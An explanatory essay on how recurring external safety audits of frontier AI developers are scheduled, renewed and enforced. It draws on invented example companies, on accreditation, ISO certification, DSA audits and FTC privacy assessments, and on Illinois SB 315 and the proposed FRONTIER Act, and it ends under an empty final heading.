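# Timing and renewal of external safety audits of AI developers

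## What is a recurring safety audit, and what expires?

A safety audit of an AI developer is an independent check of the company's safety claims and practices against stated criteria, using information that is not public. A recurring safety audit is one that the company has promised to repeat or that a law requires it to repeat. This practice is generations old in accounting but new for AI developers. Here, "AI developers" means frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The governor of Illinois signed an audit law in July 2026, and that September executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported.

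The case for outside auditors is that a developer holds most of the evidence about its own model and has a reason to shade it, because it judges whether the model is too risky to release while competing on speed and market position. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that publishing more would not solve this, because much of the detail is rightly confidential and takes an expert to read. Several of the co-authors work at organisations that might do the auditing, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have some stake in the answer. This argument supports an external audit but doesn't show that it has to recur. An audit has to recur because the developer keeps changing after the auditor leaves.

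### One developer, several kinds of check

Corvane, an invented developer, has published a safety framework, meaning its rules for assessing and reducing severe risks from its models. In it, Corvane promises to test before release whether each new model can help with biological weapons, to run a filter that blocks dangerous requests, and to review its list of threats each quarter.

If an outside laboratory spends two weeks testing Corvane's newest model on biology problems, it is doing a model evaluation, a test of what one model can do or how it behaves. METR (2026), a non-profit, did this kind of work on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR access to the finished model and to a "railfree" version, let it read the model's raw written reasoning, and answered a questionnaire. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post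 about the results. METR planned to measure which software tasks the model can complete, which is useful to know but would not show whether OpenAI keeps its own rules.

Audits draw on evaluations, which OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes as additional evidence for claims about capabilities and safeguards. That description seems right, but the evidence can be thin, and an audit that relies on it has the same limits. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the company's Astra model but got four, according to NPR. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

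Corvane may also write a self-assessment, a structured report on its own conduct. Outsiders have little reason to trust a self-assessment alone, but it is a sensible place to start. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that a developer check itself first, so that it can fix what it finds before the external reviewer arrives.

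The auditor can then assess two things, compliance and adequacy. In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether Corvane did what its framework or the law requires. Homewood and colleagues sketch a yes-or-no checklist for this, with items such as whether the company keeps an escalation procedure for the engineer on call and whether it reviews its threat model every quarter. (They call this a "review" because "audit" tends to imply a legal duty and a more formal process.) Corvane held all four of its quarterly reviews, so it passes. In an adequacy assessment, the auditor judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. If all four reviews dealt with biological weapons and nobody raised hacking, Corvane would have complied fully with a poor framework.

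*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that Anthropic's commitment to roughly yearly outside reviews covered "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Ten years of such reviews would produce a long record of compliance without establishing whether the procedures were adequate.

There is no agreement on how much checking counts as an "audit". Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify a company's claims and judge its practices against outside standards, across the whole company. Yet they also count a few weeks' work on a single system as the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels, which are grades of confidence in a finding, and they concede that some other fields would not call that an audit. No standard exists for what a rigorous audit entails, as Krywko noted in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* in September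 2026. A reader who learns that a developer "passed an audit" should therefore ask what the auditor looked at, and for how long.

Accreditation is formal recognition, usually for a fixed term, that an organisation meets a standard. The term is ambiguous here because it can apply to the developer or the auditor. An accrediting body might recognise Corvane as a developer with sound safety management, or Corvane's auditor as competent to judge. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors, along with a body that would inspect them and could revoke their accreditation. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also asks who audits the AI auditors; she runs Schellman, which sells accredited assessments, so she has a commercial interest in the answer.

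Non-profits, commercial firms and government institutes all do this work. The non-profits include METR and Transluce. NPR reports that METR takes no payment from AI companies, but discloses that free use of their products and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. The commercial firms include the big accounting firms, security assessors such as Schellman, and consultancies such as Accenture. Anthropic has agreed to embed Accenture staff in its company, and Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses. Homewood and colleagues rate the accounting firms high on compliance experience and low on AI expertise, and specialist evaluators like METR the reverse, so they suggest pairing the two. Among government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release and found faults that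 developers then fixed. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can hire and keep enough specialists to do most of the auditing, and would prefer that governments supervise private auditors.

### Three clocks

An accurate finding about 2027 remains true of 2027, but the justification for treating it as a guide to the present runs out. Three separate periods apply to an audit, although people often speak of it "expiring" on a single date.

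| Clock | What it measures | Corvane's dates |
|---|---|---|
| Audit interval | Time from one scheduled audit to the next | Reports due 1 April 2028 and 1 April 2029 |
| Validity period | Time for which others may rely on a finding | 1 April 2028 until the next report |
| Auditor's approval | Term of the auditor's own licence or accreditation | 1 September 2025 to 31 August 2028 |

A yearly audit can leave customers and officials relying on evidence more than two years old, although the name suggests evidence about a year old. Corvane's auditor, for example, examines the year from January to December 2027, spends three months writing up, and reports on 1 April 2028. The evidence is between 3 and 15 months old on the day of the report, and between 15 and 27 months old just before the next report replaces it.

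If an audit covers a period *P*, the auditor takes a time *D* to report, and readers rely on the report for a time *V*, then the oldest evidence reaches an age of *P + D + V*. For Corvane, that is 12 + 3 + 12 = 27 months. Half-yearly audits would reduce it to 6 + 3 + 6 = 15 months, and monthly audits to 1 + 3 + 1 = 5 months. Writing the report would take three of those five months, so once audits are frequent enough, faster reporting reduces the age more than extra audits do. Under yearly audits, a new model can also go more than a year before the auditor reports on it. If Corvane releases one on 2 January 2028, the first report covering it comes out in April 2029, fifteen months later.

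A finding's validity period need not match the interval between audits. If a large customer accepts findings for twelve months from the end of the year they cover, the 2027 finding expires on 31 December 2028, and Corvane has no valid finding until the following April, even though nobody has missed an audit. If the customer instead accepts findings for eighteen months from the date of the report, the 2027 finding stays valid until 1 October 2029, six months after a newer report may have contradicted it.

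There is also a case for letting findings expire when something relevant changes, as well as on a set date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, since developers constantly adjust their models and the software around them. They want each finding to list the conditions it rests on, and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. If Corvane replaces its filter on 10 May 2028, the finding about the old filter lapses after 39 days, while the finding about who signs off a release can stand. This seems right in principle, because parts of the same report go out of date at different speeds. But it is hard to decide what counts as a change. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on how large a change should trigger a new review. Until there is, much depends on Corvane telling its auditor that the filter is new and not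 merely updated.

Of the things that can expire, the auditor's own approval is the one readers of a report are least likely to check. Some proposals would have government license outside assessors, called independent verification organizations. Corvane's auditor holds a three-year licence that ends on 31 August 2028, five months into the life of the April report and two-thirds of the way through the next year under audit. The evidence in the report is as good on 1 September as it was the day before, but there is no longer a licensed body to withdraw a finding if new facts come up. A rule that treats all lapses alike will sometimes be wrong, because the reason for the lapse affects how far the report can be trusted. If the auditor left the business, the April report is probably as good as it was. If the licensing body refused renewal because the auditor's work was careless, Corvane's customers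 should doubt the report as well.

### What a second audit adds

A second audit can catch what went wrong after the first. Corvane may have run its filter faithfully throughout 2027, then loosened it in March 2028 because customers complained. The first audit could not have revealed that change, however carefully it was done. Homewood and colleagues make the general point that a single review cannot ensure long-term compliance.

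A repeat audit also shows whether the company fixed the problems the first auditor found. Suppose the auditor reported in April 2028 that Corvane had a written escalation procedure but half the engineers had never seen it, and Corvane replies that it has trained them. Without a return visit, this is another of the developer's claims about itself that an audit is meant to check. Quick repairs especially need checking because, as Homewood and colleagues note, a company may settle for an inadequate fix if it is in a hurry to continue training or release a model.

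A developer that expects the auditor back next year also has a reason to keep its records and habits in order in the meantime. Homewood and colleagues cite studies from outside AI in which employees tended to perform better when they expected an audit, and others in which they felt more accountable to colleagues and managers. The mechanism is ordinary enough that it probably applies to AI developers to some degree, but no one knows how strong the effect is in a research laboratory, where much of what matters is judgement rather than procedure.

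Recurring audits give an auditor a financial reason not to upset the client, because an auditor who hopes to return every year has future fees at stake as well as the current one. Homewood and colleagues think this pressure may be worst for small auditors, who could get much of their income from one large developer. Banning fees that depend on an audit's result does not remove the pressure because, as Brundage and colleagues observe, the auditor may still fear losing future work or access. They would prefer that the money not come from the audited company at all.

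### What makes a deadline bind

Corvane's next report is due on 1 April 2029. If it does not appear, any consequences will depend on arrangements outside the audit. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who earlier led responsible-AI strategy at Meta, says that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026).

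Publication is the mildest of these tools. If Corvane has to publish a summary by a known date, journalists and customers can see if it misses the deadline. How much else they learn depends on what the company must disclose. Homewood and colleagues note that technology companies commonly advertise an information-security certificate but keep the report behind it confidential. Outsiders can then notice a missing certificate but cannot learn what the auditor criticised. A developer with the right to approve the auditor's text, as OpenAI had over METR's post, could soften the text or delay its publication.

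A penalty requires an authority that has the power to impose it and is willing to open a case. A voluntary pledge normally has no such authority to enforce it. Even under a law, Corvane pays nothing until the regulator acts, so it may be better off filing late if the fine is small or the regulator is busy.

Loss of status, by contrast, takes effect without anyone having to act. If Corvane's certificate ends on 1 April 2029, delay hurts Corvane, provided that something depends on the certificate, such as a government contract, an insurance policy or permission to release a model. Homewood and colleagues set out options for a developer that fails a review, from carrying on as before to holding back certain releases or training runs until it complies in every area. They expect the strictest option to give the strongest incentive, but also to be the most expensive and to lose the most staff goodwill.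 That option is also weak as a deadline, because the more that stops when a certificate lapses, the harder Corvane, its customers and perhaps the regulator will press for an extension, a formal decision to move the date while the old status stays valid.

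## How does a cycle of self-assessment, outside review and renewal work?

Universities and hospitals have for decades faced deadlines for renewing their accreditation. A US college that loses accreditation can also lose federal student aid, and a hospital that loses it must satisfy government inspectors instead before Medicare will pay its bills. Accreditors therefore start work long before accreditation expires, and they can make decisions other than granting or refusing renewal.

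### One accreditation cycle, step by step

ABET, a non-profit that accredits engineering and computing degrees in the United States and abroad, has a cycle with clear steps and fixed terms. The cycle starts from published standards for students, teaching staff, curriculum and facilities, with extra criteria for each branch of engineering. Standards prevent a university from choosing the criteria it is judged by, but only if it is possible to fail them. If a criterion requires only "a process" for improving the course, even a bad process will satisfy it.

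A university that wants a review requests one by the end of January and submits a self-study by 1 July. In it, the department explains how the degree meets each criterion and attaches evidence. Much of the benefit may come from writing the self-study, because people who have to describe a procedure find out whether anyone follows it. The danger is that staff write what they know accreditors like to read and mention problems, such as a run-down laboratory, only deep in the document. Defenders correctly reply that even a flattering self-study commits the university to specific claims that visitors can test, but this helps only if the visitors do test them.

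Volunteers from industry and other universities read the self-study, ask for whatever is missing and decide what to look at. In the autumn they spend about three days on campus, talking to students and staff and reading student work. A visit can reveal differences between what the university wrote and what it does, although the university knows the dates and can clean things up beforehand. The Joint Commission, the best-known US accreditor of hospitals, reduces this problem by sending surveyors unannounced, roughly every three years. They trace individual patients' care from department to department. An auditor could do much the same at Corvane by picking one model release and following it through every test, meeting and signature.

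ABET's visitors sort their findings into deficiencies (the degree fails a criterion), weaknesses (it meets one, but not strongly enough to be relied on) and concerns (it might fail one later). The university has seven days to correct errors of fact. After the draft findings arrive, it has another 30 days to reply and can include proof that it has already fixed a problem. This makes the findings more accurate and gets some repairs done early. It also lets the university argue for softer wording, but ABET can keep the finding despite its objections. OpenAI's right to approve METR's post gave it much more power than this.

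A commission, not the visiting team, votes on the result the following July.

| Decision | When the commission usually chooses it | Usual term |
|---|---|---|
| Full term | No deficiencies or weaknesses | Six years |
| Short term, with a report or a return visit | A weakness but no deficiency | Two years |
| Conditional ("show cause") | A deficiency in a degree that already has accreditation | Two years |
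| Refusal | A deficiency that outlasts a conditional term, or one in a new degree | None |

A department on a short term reports back only on its weaknesses, and if it has fixed them, it keeps its accreditation until the next full review. The cycle then begins again with a new self-study, in which the department must report what became of the earlier findings. US accreditors of whole universities mostly use longer cycles of seven to ten years, with some check in between. These cycles are slow by AI standards. A frontier developer may release several models in the roughly eighteen months between the university's request and ABET's decision.

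The graded terms are the part most worth copying. An accreditor that could only grant six years or refuse would nearly always grant six years, since refusal punishes students for a fault that might take one summer to fix. A two-year term causes the department only some extra work and embarrassment, so the accreditor is more willing to use it. Corvane's auditor would be in the same position. It would be very unlikely to halt the company's releases because half its engineers had not seen an escalation procedure, but it could plausibly grant an approval for six months instead of twelve.

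One risk of conditional status is that it never ends. Each time the deadline arrives, refusal still looks harsh and the organisation can usually point to some progress, so the accreditor renews the condition. US government rules limit how long accreditors can allow. Rules that took effect in 2020 let an accreditor give a failing college up to four years to comply, or one and a half times the length of its longest course if that is shorter. The older rules generally allowed two years at most, with extensions for "good cause". Defenders of the longer period say that real repairs, such as hiring staff or rebuilding finances, take time, and that students should not lose a degree halfway through. These are good reasons for a generous first deadline but weaker ones for a third or fourth, and a condition with no final deadline is close to full approval.

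### Certificates that need yearly visits

Management-system certification runs on a similar cycle with shorter gaps. A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and internal checks an organisation uses to run part of its work. International standards such as ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security set out what such a system must contain. Another standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, governs the certification bodies, the firms that audit the systems and issue the certificates.

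The first audit has two stages. The auditors read the documents and judge whether the company is ready, then return to see whether the system works in practice. According to Brand Compliance's *What is a certification cycle?*, a certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit in each of the first two and a full recertification before the third year ends. Surveillance audits are smaller. The auditor reviews earlier failings and the company's internal audits, management reviews and updated documents, according to Amtivo's *The Three-Year Certification Cycle*. Both firms sell certification. If a company refuses these visits, the certification body has to suspend the certificate. The auditors must confirm that a serious failing has been fixed before the certification body can certify or recertify the company, but they may accept a plan to fix a minor one.

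Some certification bodies have tried issuing one-year certificates within the three-year cycle, to get clients to pay for the next visit and to make it harder for them to misuse a certificate after dropping out. In March 2026 European Accreditation, the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies, ruled that this does not conform to the standard, because a certificate has to show the date on which the whole cycle ends. The ruling keeps certificates consistent, but a customer who sees one with sixteen months left cannot tell from the document whether last year's surveillance audit took place, and has to ask the certification body whether the certificate is still in force.

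ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies this approach to AI. It requires an organisation to have an AI policy, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, audit itself and have senior management review the results. Frontier developers have started to use it. Anthropic, for example, announced in January 2025 that Schellman had certified it under the standard.

Such a certificate is very little evidence that a frontier model is safe. The auditors check how the company manages AI risk and do not measure what any model can do. The company decides what the audit covers and sets its own criteria for how much risk to accept. As with a compliance audit, Corvane could pass while following a rule that accepts more biological risk than most outside biologists would. *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018) quotes a security specialist on the older information-security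 certificate. He compares the company to an athlete who "gets to design their own high-jump bar" and then clears it, while the certifier confirms the jump.

Defenders of these certificates can fairly say that nobody meant them to judge a product. ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars companies from using the certification mark in a way that suggests a product has passed. A standard that fits both a hospital's scheduling software and a frontier model also has to leave the risk criteria to the user. And a company that has no orderly way to record and review its risks would be hard to audit for anything else. So an AI developer's customers can reasonably ask for the certificate first, but they would be wrong to ask for nothing more.

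### Yearly audits of the largest online platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires audits of platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and two rounds have been completed. According to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), Article 37 requires each company to hire an independent auditor at least once a year to check its compliance, and an auditor whose opinion is not positive must recommend changes. The company then has a month to say what it will do about the recommendations, and must give reasons if it rejects any. Although these audits concern matters such as content moderation and advertising, they are probably the nearest precedent for legally required audits of AI developers. Cooley, a law firm that advises companies on DSA audits, likens the new Illinois AI audit to them.

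The duties began for the first group of platforms in late August 2023. The companies published their first reports in late November 2024 and the second set a year later. Evidence from the first weeks was therefore 15 months old when the public saw it and 27 months old when a newer report replaced it, the same ages as in Corvane's case. The law allows some of this delay, because a company may wait up to three months after receiving its report before publishing it. Two newer platforms, Temu and XNXX, had published nothing by December 2025.

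KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the rounds. KPMG carries out some of these audits itself.

| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms and search engines with reports | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 84% | 83% |
| Individual duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Individual duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
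| Individual duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinions barely changed, partly because one failed duty normally makes the whole opinion negative. Results on individual duties are more encouraging. Negative opinions on recommender systems, the software that picks what each user sees, fell from between 13% and 25% to zero. But negative opinions on the duty to tell people promptly about decisions on content they reported, and how to contest them, rose from 15% to 43%. KPMG also found little evidence that companies' quick fixes in content moderation last.

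The halving of negative opinions probably also overstates the improvement. The three shares add up to 100% in each year, so they evidently exclude every duty on which an auditor declined to reach a conclusion. Excluding those duties can make a large difference, as the case of X, formerly Twitter, shows.

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one to issue negative conclusions on the duties to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to civic debate or public health. It found that X had not properly examined how its recommender system and advertising affected those risks, and that X could not produce one assessment it claimed to have made. Albert (2025) recounts in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that X declined to carry out the recommendations and then hired a different auditor, BDO. The European Commission was already investigating X on the same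 duties, and BDO followed an industry group's guidance that auditors should in many cases give no conclusion while an investigation is open. BDO still gave a negative overall opinion because so many investigations were open, but X received no negative opinion on any individual duty in the second round, and nothing in this process had required it to fix the problems FTI had found.

The auditors defend withholding opinions by arguing that the Commission may hold evidence they have not seen. X argued that the Commission might read the law differently from FTI. Changing auditors is legal, and other EU audit rules require it periodically to protect independence. Albert accepts the case for rotation but finds X's timing conspicuous. He also notes that withholding opinions removes outside scrutiny in the cases where it matters most, possibly for years if a company appeals. His objection seems stronger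 than the auditors' defence, because an auditor can state a conclusion and list the evidence it did not have.

The audits have also been narrow. The systemic-risk duties are the part of the DSA that most resembles a frontier developer's safety framework, because in both the company identifies its own risks and picks its own remedies. Albert read all nineteen first-round reports and found that auditors mostly checked whether a company had a documented process and whether its paperwork matched the law. For example, platforms must make an extra risk assessment before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact. At least three auditors recommended clearer policies on when to do this, but didn't say whether any launch that year should have triggered one. Their caution in the first year was partly understandable because they had no settled benchmarks. Even in the second round, only 30%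 of opinions on the duty to reduce systemic risks were plainly positive, while 43% came with comments, 9% were negative and 17% reached no conclusion. An AI safety audit with equally open-ended criteria would probably produce the same mix of comments and inconclusive opinions.

### Facebook's privacy assessments

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used recurring outside reviews for longer. Companies that settle privacy cases with the FTC often accept 20-year orders that require an independent assessment of their privacy programme every two years. Facebook accepted one in 2012, after the FTC accused it of letting outside app developers see information that users had marked as private.

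Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, illicitly collected Facebook users' data between 2014 and 2016. As many as 87 million users may have been affected, according to *FOIA Cases* by EPIC, a privacy advocacy group that used a records request to get PwC's assessments of Facebook released. PwC, an accounting firm, assessed Facebook for the period from February 2015 to February 2017 and concluded that the company's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness", although Facebook had learned of the breach in late 2015. MIT Technology Review reported in 2018 that nobody outside knew whether Facebook had told PwC about the breach.

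The assessor was independent and the reviews came on schedule, but the result was still badly wrong. A yearly review might have missed the problem too, because the main fault was in what the assessors checked. Gray explains that Google and Facebook had both chosen a type of audit called an attestation, in which management makes statements about its controls and picks the criteria, and an outsider confirms that the statements hold. This can become circular, with the assessor certifying that a company's programme is reasonable because the company says it is. Google's attestation consisted of seven points, including that it had a written privacy programme and staff who worked on it. Its assessors used the same list for everything from email to self-driving cars, and left one large acquisition, Motorola, out of the review for more than a year.

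Gray points out that FTC privacy cases usually come from things a company overlooked. A looser method might have been enough for companies that knew their own weak spots, but managers cannot vouch for a control they never thought of. Much the same is true of AI developers. If Corvane's managers never raise hacking, the auditor has no statement about it to confirm. Gray does not dismiss the method, and argues that an attestation with enough detail would look very much like an audit.

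After the scandal, Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter FTC order, which took effect in 2020. Under the order, only the FTC and an independent committee of the company's board could approve or remove the assessor. The assessor had to make its own checks instead of relying solely on management's word, and meet the board committee every quarter without managers present. The new assessor, the consultancy Protiviti, examined the six months to April 2021. It reported that the main foundations were in place but that "substantial additional work is required".

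Protiviti's report was much more useful than PwC's. The new rules probably don't explain all of the difference, because Protiviti was assessing a programme only months old and the order had set more detailed requirements for it. Still, the assessor now had independent standing and access, and it produced criticism that the regulator could use.

Protiviti's report reached the FTC in July 2021, but the commissioners did not act on it until May 2023, when they issued the FTC's *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order*, which drew heavily on its findings. They proposed to stop the company, by then called Meta, from releasing any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy programme had no material gaps. This would have worked like conditional accreditation with a real penalty. Meta replied that it had spent "vast resources" on an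 industry-leading programme and that the proposal was baseless (Insurance Journal (2023)). It also went to court, and in 2026 its lawyer was still arguing that a federal judge, not the FTC, had authority over the settlement (Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*). By then, the second and third two-yearly assessments would have fallen due, while the consequences of the first remained unsettled.

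Critics disagree about whether this kind of supervision is too weak or too heavy. William Kovacic, a former FTC commissioner, told the Daily Herald that the country had been trying to do it "on the cheap" by leaving companies to hire their own assessors. Lawyers who represent companies object to how long it lasts. Kelley Drye's *Rethinking FTC Order Duration*, written in support of shorter orders after X asked the FTC to lift or change its own, argues that 20-year orders keep audits going long after a company has shown that it complies, and tie the company to outdated procedures. It proposes ten years as the default. Both complaints can be true, since a company can spend heavily for two decades on reviews that examine the wrong things.

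A newer settlement partly meets both. Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States* (2026) describes a ten-year agreement between Meta and 29 states over harm to children and teenagers, which a federal judge approved in August 2026. Meta and a committee of the states choose the auditor together, and the auditor publishes summaries of its reports. If the auditor finds a material gap, Meta must produce a plan to correct it, and the auditor reviews the plan.

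## What audit schedules do AI laws and bills set?

The agreement with the 29 states binds only Meta, but several laws now set review dates for every frontier developer above a certain size. Most of these laws leave the review to the developer. California requires each large developer to review its own safety framework once a year, and New York will do the same from January 2027. Illinois will require a yearly outside audit from 2028. A bill in the US Congress would require outside reports on the largest developers at least every six months.

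The Illinois audit comes from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually known as SB 315. The federal proposal is the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, which is still a bill. The table is current as of December 2026. It includes a New York City law on hiring software because employers have had to meet its yearly audit deadline since 2023. "Operations" are the calculations used to train a model.

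| Law or bill | Who is covered | What is checked | Interval | First date | Publication deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations, with revenue over $500 million in the previous calendar year | Compliance with the Act's main section, including the developer's own framework | Auditor hired yearly | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after qualifying if later | 30 days after the developer receives the report | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
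| FRONTIER Act, large developers (bill) | Same computing threshold; over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months | Compliance with the framework | Auditor hired yearly | One year after enactment, or 90 days after qualifying if later | 30 days after receipt | $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers (bill) | Same computing threshold; over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending in 36 months | Adequacy of the framework, governance and safeguards | Report at least every six months | One year after an available assessor first gets a licence, or 90 days after qualifying if later | 30 days after receipt | $1 million per violation per day |
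| California SB 53 | As in Illinois | The developer's framework, by the developer | Yearly | 1 January 2026 | No audit report to publish | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | As in Illinois | The developer's framework, by the developer | Yearly | 1 January 2027 | No audit report to publish | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| EU code of practice | Developers that signed it and have models with "systemic risk" | The framework and the leading models, by the developer | Yearly for the framework, six-monthly for the models | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | No fixed date | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the EU AI Act |
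| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers using automated tools to hire or promote | Selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity | Audit no more than a year old when the tool is used | July 2023 | Before use | $500 to $1,500 per violation |

### Illinois sets a date for hiring the auditor

SB 315 requires a large developer to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" from 1 January 2028, but it sets no deadline for finishing the audit. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If the auditor takes fourteen months to deliver the report, the publication deadline moves back too.

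The attorney general could argue that the Act requires a finished audit every year. A separate section penalises a developer that "fails to have a third party perform" the audit, so signing a contract without an audit being done is clearly not enough. The attorney general's reading seems closer to what legislators wanted. Even so, the Act sets no date on which an audit becomes late, and a developer's lawyers would point that out. One extra clause would fix this, such as a requirement that the auditor report within four months of being hired.

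The Illinois General Assembly also left "annually" undefined. If it means once per calendar year, a developer could hire an auditor in January 2028 and the next one in December 2029, almost two years later. The Act doesn't set the period that an audit must cover, either. This matters most for the first audit, because the duty to have a framework and the duty to hire an auditor begin on the same day. An auditor who started work on 1 January 2028 would have no past compliance with the Illinois law to examine, although most of the companies will have been following a framework under California's law since 2026.

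Illinois limits only how long the developer can hold the report before publishing it. In terms of the earlier formula for the age of evidence, *P + D + V*, it does not set the period covered, the time the auditor takes, or how long readers rely on the result.

### A developer that qualifies in March 2028

Tessaly, another invented developer, earned $700 million in 2027. On 15 March 2028 it starts training its first model above the computing threshold. The Act's definition includes a company that "initiates the training" of such a model, so Tessaly probably becomes a large frontier developer that day rather than when it finishes the model.

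| Date | What happens | What sets the date |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2028 | Tessaly must have published a framework and be following it | The Act, which gives no grace period |
| 13 June 2028 | Tessaly must have hired its first auditor | 90 days after qualifying |
| 15 October 2028 | The auditor delivers its report | An assumed four months' work |
| 14 November 2028 | Tessaly must publish the summary and redacted report | 30 days after receipt |
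| 13 June 2029 | Tessaly must hire an auditor again | The Act, if "annually" means every twelve months |
| 31 December 2029 | Latest date for that second hiring | The Act, if "annually" means every calendar year |

Tessaly would have had until 30 May to hire an auditor if it had qualified on 1 March, and until 29 June if it had qualified on 31 March. These dates are right only if the 90 days are a deadline. Under a more generous reading, the yearly duty only begins on the ninetieth day, which would let Tessaly wait until later in its first year.

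The schedule is quite different if Tessaly already has a large enough model and its sales pass $500 million in March 2028. Illinois uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so Tessaly doesn't become a large developer until 1 January 2029 and has until 1 April 2029 to hire an auditor. If the audit again takes four months and publication another 30 days, the first report comes out at the end of August 2029, about seventeen months after sales passed $500 million. Small companies need some protection from sudden duties, but AI companies can grow a great deal in that time.

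The federal bill would shorten this delay by requiring a size check on the first day of every month, based on the previous 36 months. It also counts spending, so a laboratory with $200 million of revenue and $3 billion of spending on AI would need the federal audit but not the Illinois one.

### What Illinois asks of the auditor, and what a missed audit costs

The Illinois audit must cover the developer's framework, its transparency reports on new models, its summaries of risk from internal use, and whether it has made misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as, roughly, a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The audit report must include a detailed assessment of internal controls and name the people who did the audit.

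This is still a compliance audit. The developer must describe how it reviews whether its safeguards are adequate, and the auditor can check whether those reviews took place. The Act does not require the auditor to judge whether the developer's conclusions were correct. Corvane, which held four reviews on time but never discussed hacking, could do well in such an audit.

A first violation costs at most $1 million, or 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company covered, and only the attorney general can sue. The Act is stricter about disclosure statements, which list a company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. From 1 January 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current statement, which it must renew every year. Skipping a safety audit does not lead to a similar ban. The fine for operating without a statement is only $1,000 a day,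 though, which is unlikely to deter any developer.

This arrangement can reasonably be defended, because a late audit may be the auditor's fault and shutting down a model would harm the hospitals and businesses that use it. The state must also publish a list of the developers that file disclosure statements, so journalists and customers will know which companies owe an audit, even if they can't tell when it is overdue.

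### The federal bill's two kinds of review

The FRONTIER Act requires large developers to have a yearly compliance audit, and its wording is nearly the same as Illinois's. Both require the developer to "retain" an auditor each year but set no deadline for the auditor's report.

The bill handles very large developers better. They must hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) to continuously assess the adequacy of their framework, governance and safeguards. The IVO must "prepare and submit" a report at least once every six months, so the deadline applies to the report itself. The IVO sends the report to the developer and to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, at the same time. This makes it much harder, if not impossible, for the developer to negotiate over a draft that officials have not seen.

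The IVO chooses how often to report, with a maximum interval of six months, based on how severe the risks are and how fast they change. The argument for this flexibility is that nobody knows the right interval, and a company about to train a much more capable model needs more attention than one selling last year's model. But the developer hires the IVO, and an IVO that insists on monthly reports is more expensive and more annoying to work with than one that accepts two a year, so six months could easily become the normal interval. The risk of losing its licence for poor work gives the IVO a reason to report more often. The bill also provides for extra reports when new information undermines an old finding, and lets the Under Secretary order an assessment at any time.

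The follow-up is fast. If a very large developer receives a report on 1 March 2030, the dates are:

- 15 March (14 days): the developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommendations.
- 22 March (7 more days, if the developer used all 14): the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
- 31 March (30 days from receipt): the developer sends the Under Secretary a post-assessment report that includes the opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the original report.

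This is much quicker than the Digital Services Act's timetable for online platforms, but two weeks is often too short for a developer to do more than promise a repair. If the developer says it will retrain its filter by summer, the IVO has to judge the plan. It may not check the result until the next report, which could be as late as September.

The bill's penalties also apply mainly to missed steps. A very large developer can owe up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, give it access, respond to it or publish its report. The list of violations does not include disagreeing with the IVO and leaving the problem in place. The Under Secretary could perhaps close this gap, since the bill calls for regulations on the circumstances "mandating corrective action". The bill allows emergency orders for an imminent catastrophe, but a developer with a serious, non-urgent weakness could meet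 every deadline without fixing it, much as X did after its first DSA audit.

### When the federal reports would start

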